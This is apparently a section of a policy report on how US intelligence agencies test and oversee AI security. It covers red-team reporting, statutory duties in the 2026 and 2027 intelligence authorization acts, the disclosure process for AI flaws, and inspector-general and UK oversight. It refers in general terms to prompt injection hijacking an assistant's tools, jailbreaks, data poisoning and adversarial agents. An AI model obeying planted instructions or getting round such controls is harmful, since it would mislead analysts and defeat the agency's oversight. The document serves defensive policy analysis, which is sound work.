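Critics have good reason to worry that a clean red-team report will persuade an official to approve an unsafe system. Nasr and colleagues' tests of 12 defences show how easily researchers can get reassuring results by using weak attacks. People who want a system approved also have little incentive to hire the strongest attackers or give them more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Defense Department to go beyond vendor-run pilot programs and to allow red-teaming before deployment.

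Red-teaming is worth doing because the other evidence is usually worse. A developer's account of its safety training doesn't show how a model behaves under attack, and mathematical guarantees cover only narrow kinds of failure. Agencies can also use red-team tests to compare products. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model both in the original competition and when researchers replayed the successful attacks, so an agency choosing between those 13 models would have had good reason to prefer it.

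A successful attack that the red team can repeat proves that a weakness exists and gives engineers something to fix. Failed attacks, however many, can only lower the estimated success rate of similar attacks. They can't show that a system has no weakness, so agencies still need software limits on what an assistant can do, even when every attack fails. The red team can look for mistakes in that software too.

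The official deciding on the shipyard assistant should ask the red team to report, along with its success rate, what level of access it had, how many different ideas it tried, how long it spent and whether it knew how the defences worked. The team should also list what it would have tried next, because a long list of promising ideas would be a reason to extend the test before signing.

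## What must agencies assess by law, and who checks that they do?

Congress requires each US intelligence agency to have a chief AI officer and to track how well its AI works. It has also ordered testing standards for models, but the law doesn't expressly require the tests to include attacks. Inspectors general, auditors and congressional committees check the agencies' work, mostly in secret. The few findings they have published are about missing records and basic security lapses, not attacks on models.

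### Duties already in law

Congress directs the intelligence community through a yearly intelligence authorization act, which it usually attaches to the defense bill. Section 6504 of the act for fiscal year 2025 gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law. It requires the center to write guidance on defending against techniques for studying or manipulating AI systems, and to promote secure use of AI among operators of national security systems and defense contractors.

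The U.S. act for fiscal year 2026, in force since December 2025, is more specific. The table summarizes the main duties it imposes.

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 6601 | The NSA publishes guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states | None |
| 6602 | Each agency has a chief AI officer and tracks the performance of the AI it builds or buys | None |
| 6602 | The community's chief information officer identifies AI systems that several agencies could share | One year |
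| 6603 | The community's chief AI officer, or another official the Director chooses, sets testing standards in proportion to risk | None |

The NSA's guidance under section 6601 must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the points in its supply chain where a foreign state could steal or sabotage it. The NSA can share the guidance with companies and researchers as well as agencies, but nobody has to follow it.

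Section 6602 mostly gave a new title to officials who already led each agency's work on AI. Its main new requirement is the tracking. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which the House and Senate committees negotiated together, says agencies should record where a system's training data came from, if that information is readily available. They should also keep testing the system in real conditions and decide in advance what would make them retrain or retire it.

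Section 6603 covers models like the one inside the shipyard assistant. The Director must apply the community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models that agencies host on classified networks. An agency therefore can't treat an open-weight model as exempt just because someone else built it. The section also calls for a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before buying them.

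None of these three sections requires a report to Congress on the results. Because there are so few deadlines, it is also hard to show that an agency is late.

### Does it matter that the law leaves out security?

Section 6603 lists what the testing standards must cover: performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Neither this list nor the similar list for tracking in section 6602 includes security.

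The omission may not matter much legally. An official could reasonably treat security as part of trustworthiness, as NIST does in its general framework for AI risk, which lists "secure and resilient" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Agencies must also check the security of any national security system before authorizing it, whatever the AI standards contain.

The list of qualities could affect which tests people write. An object detector could score well on every listed quality with ordinary pictures and still miss a vehicle with a pattern on its roof computed to fool the detector. The law's examples of uses are machine translation, object detection and object recognition. It doesn't mention assistants or agents, which are more exposed to planted instructions, though the standards can cover them too.

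Congress named these dangers elsewhere in the same defense act. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 1512 requires a Defense Department policy on AI security that addresses data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access, and section 1533 requires a framework for assessing models that includes security requirements. Those sections presumably cover the nine members of the intelligence community that belong to the department, such as the NSA and NGA. The other nine members, including the CIA and the FBI, are covered only by the list that omits security.

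An agency outside the Defense Department could meet the wording of section 6603 without having a red team attack its model. The chief AI officer could fix this without a new law by adding attack tests to the standards.

### The 2027 bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would go much further. The committee approved it 14 to 3 on May 20, 2026, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version on July 20. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that the House version would create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community and give the community's inspector general new powers.

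Neither version had become law by December 8, when the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defense bill.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence authorization act, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The provisions below are the Senate committee's. Negotiators often change or drop such proposals, as they did a year earlier with the House's plan for rules on training models with classified data.

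**Sharing threats with developers (section 701).** The AI Security Center would run a three-year pilot program to give AI developers intelligence about foreign attempts to break into their networks, copy their models or sabotage their training data. This could help developers keep poisoned pages out of their training data, because an intelligence agency may know which websites a foreign service runs. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in how the government engages leading AI companies on foreign espionage. The pilot would cover only developers that supply the intelligence community or the Defense Department, so a group that publishes an open-weight model but has no government contract would not qualify, even if an agency used its model.

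Section 703 would give the Director a year to review whether the intelligence community's systems for identifying users and controlling access work for AI agents. The review would cover how an agent proves that it isn't a person, which of its user's clearances it receives, and whether the agency can trace each action to a cleared individual. Until the review was complete, departments outside the community could not use its information in their own agents. This restriction would limit the damage from a hijacked agent, but a pause of up to a year would conflict with the president's push for speed.

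The bill defines an agent as a system that chooses actions and can carry them out directly. It excludes systems that only inform or advise a person. The shipyard assistant would therefore probably fall outside the rules until the agency switched on its message tool, although an assistant without tools can still mislead an analyst.

Section 703 would also create, within 180 days, a process to track security incidents involving AI at every agency. This would fill an important gap, although the process would miss attacks that no one noticed.

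Section 704 of the bill would have the AI Security Center offer outside researchers a subsidized, secure test-bed for studying attacks on AI, including attacks on unreleased commercial models if their developers agreed. The center could restrict publication only to protect classified or proprietary information. This would let more people attack realistic systems, which secrecy now makes difficult. The section needs some redrafting because it tells the center to use resources provided under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

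Under section 708, IARPA would study what happens when an adversary's AI interacts directly with an agency's. For example, an attacker's agent might send messages to an agency's agent and adjust them after each reply, much faster than a person could. IARPA would have to start the research within 90 days of the law taking effect, if money was available, and brief Congress within 180 days. That could leave only three months for the work, so the first briefing would probably describe the problem more than solve it.

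The bill would also require a classified report to the intelligence committees every 180 days on new uses of AI that agencies are considering (section 705). Each report would describe which tests have been done and which are still needed. Of all the proposals, this requirement comes closest to making agencies explain their testing before they deploy a system.

### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

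Intelligence agencies look for flaws in other countries' systems, and those systems often run the same software as American ones. If the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can tell the maker, who can then protect everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under a charter dated November 15, 2017. It works roughly as follows:

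1. An agency that learns of a flaw the public doesn't know about submits it to the NSA, which administers the process.
2. The NSA notifies the other agencies that take part, and those with a stake say whether they agree with the first agency's recommendation.
3. A board of agencies weighs how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw and how useful it is for intelligence. If the members can't agree, they vote.
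4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the maker, normally within days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year.

Keeping a software flaw secret can cause serious harm. The NSA exploited one in Microsoft Windows for years before someone stole the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

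Section 710 of S. 4615 would give the NSA's director 90 days to evaluate whether the process can handle flaws in AI systems. The bill's definition of such flaws covers evasion, poisoning, attacks on privacy, model theft and ways around a model's safety or access controls. If the process proved inadequate and the flaws deserved review, the director would have another 30 days to set up a way to handle them.

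There are good reasons to doubt that it is adequate. Disclosure helps most when the maker can fix the flaw, but a weakness in a model may have no patch, because attackers can reword an instruction that the model has learned to resist. Even if the developer of an open-weight model releases a better version, people who downloaded the old one may keep running it.

A flaw may also affect many companies' models at once, as some did in Gray Swan's competition, so the government might have to notify dozens of developers. Each extra notice makes a leak more likely. Under the bill, the NSA would assess whether there would be an "unduly large volume" of notifications.

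It is also unclear what counts as one flaw. Reviewing every working jailbreak separately would overwhelm the board, but a general method for writing jailbreaks might be too broad for any single company to fix. The 2017 charter excludes the misuse of a product's available features, and someone could argue that this covers prompt injection, since language models are meant to read text and follow instructions.

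The questions in the process are still useful for AI flaws, and the charter allows options between full disclosure and silence. For example, the government can tell selected organizations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw. That may suit a flaw with no patch, because an agency can remove an assistant's message tool without knowing which wording would hijack it. Agencies also have a strong reason to share AI flaws, since they run many of the same models as their targets. If a hacking team kept a prompt injection secret, the official approving the shipyard assistant might not know about it.

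### How AI changes the case for secrecy

The bill would also require a briefing on ordinary software flaws that AI finds. One question is whether faster discovery by outsiders changes the balance between secrecy and disclosure. It probably does, because a secret flaw is worth keeping only while few others know about it. If outsiders have a chance *r* of finding it in any year, the chance that it stays secret for *t* years is:

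P(still secret) = (1 − *r*)ᵗ

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders discovered about 5.7 percent of one collection of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75 percent chance of staying secret for five years. If AI raised the yearly rate to a hypothetical 50 percent, the chance would fall to about 3 percent. The agency would lose most of the intelligence value, and American systems would be in danger much sooner.

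The number of flaws is also a problem. The government disclosed 39 through the process in 2023, according to an unclassified ODNI report, a tiny fraction of the number software makers now fix in a month. The process covers only flaws that the government learns of first, but an agency that uses AI to search for them could soon find more than a board of officials can discuss one at a time.

### What the president changed

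Presidents also set rules for AI in national security, and can replace them much faster than Congress can change a law. In a memorandum of October 2024, NSM-25, President Biden told agencies to adopt AI while managing its risks. An accompanying framework banned some uses and set minimum practices for others, labeled high-impact. Agencies had to assess the risks of those uses, test them in realistic conditions, train their operators and list them in a yearly inventory. A chief AI officer could waive a practice, but had to report the waiver.

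President Trump's NSPM-11 revoked the memorandum and its guidance in June 2026. It emphasizes speed and the government's control over its suppliers more than the memorandum did. It also calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to protect leading models and the data centers that power them, Government Executive reported. No replacement for the framework is public, so outsiders can't tell which of the old bans and testing rules still apply.

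The duties in the intelligence acts remain in force because a president can't revoke a law. But some proposed duties would depend on presidential policy. S. 4615 would require reports on high-impact uses of AI "as that term is defined under policies of the executive branch", so a president could reduce what agencies have to report under that part of the bill by narrowing the definition.

### Inspectors general and auditors

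An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. The most relevant public findings are old. In 2020, the Defense Department's inspector general audited the protection of AI data and found that military organizations and contractors had not consistently enforced strong passwords, checked for unusual activity or scanned for viruses. In a later joint review, the Defense Department's and NSA's inspectors general found the gaps in the NSA's records of its own AI that the ACLU cited in its lawsuit.

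These findings are serious because an agency can't test a system it doesn't know it has, and someone who steals a password doesn't need to attack the model. But they show little about how agencies handle poisoning or prompt injection in 2026, which inspectors general may have examined in classified reports. The independence of inspectors general has also been less secure since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

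The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. GAO has less access to intelligence agencies. Under policy from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, they should generally cooperate with GAO but may withhold some information. GAO also can't sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

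GAO can still produce useful findings when it has access. Its December 2025 report on security clearances, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence endorsed, raised concerns about the reliability of the data that ODNI collects from agencies and found that ODNI had not given them adequate guidance on checking it. The proposed register of AI incidents would also depend on agencies reporting accurately about themselves, so its data could be unreliable too unless someone audits the entries.

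### What the intelligence committees can see

The House and Senate intelligence committees have the widest access of any outside overseers. They can receive classified briefings, and they write a classified annex to each authorization act. The annex contains a spending schedule that has the force of law, so part of what Congress requires of the agencies is secret. Those secret requirements could include instructions on AI security that do not appear in the public acts.

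Access doesn't guarantee that agencies comply. The 2025 act required a working group on lessons from the war in Ukraine. A year later, the Senate Intelligence Committee and its House counterpart complained that nobody had set it up and that the intelligence community had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries". That case had nothing to do with AI, but it shows that an agency can ignore even a clear legal duty for some time. The 2026 act's AI duties would be easier to neglect because they set few deadlines and require no reports.

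Secrecy within the government also impedes oversight. The Senate committee says barriers between military and intelligence space programs make its oversight harder. AI could raise the same problem, since systems such as Maven serve both military commanders and intelligence analysts.

Members also disagree about how well their own committee works. Senator Ron Wyden proposed two amendments to the classified annex for 2027, about intelligence activities that worried him. The chairman ruled that they had missed the deadline, and the committee upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that he had submitted them five days before the meeting and could not recall a similar refusal in more than 25 years on the committee. He and Senator Martin Heinrich voted against the bill, citing the lack of debate. The public doesn't know what the activities were or whether they involved AI.

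Employees who see a problem can report it to the committees directly, but they need instructions for doing so without exposing secrets. S. 4615 would let them proceed if the Director did not provide those instructions within seven days. The committee rejected Wyden's broader whistleblower amendment by 9 votes to 8. Whistleblower protections could be especially useful for AI security, because an engineer who saw a red team successfully attack a system may be the only person willing to tell Congress that an official approved it anyway.

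### The United Kingdom

Britain appears to have no public law like section 6603 in the United States, which sets testing standards for intelligence agencies' AI. The main strength of the British system is regular outside inspection. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads a body that inspects how the agencies use surveillance powers, and a panel of technical experts advises it. Other senior judges must approve the most intrusive warrants.

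These inspectors look mainly at legality and privacy. A 2024 law made it easier for the agencies to keep and examine large datasets in which people have little expectation of privacy, partly because the agencies had argued that the older rules made it hard to train machine-learning models. A judge usually has to approve the categories of data, but that approval doesn't show whether someone has poisoned the data. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine wider questions and see classified material, though ministers can withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from its reports.
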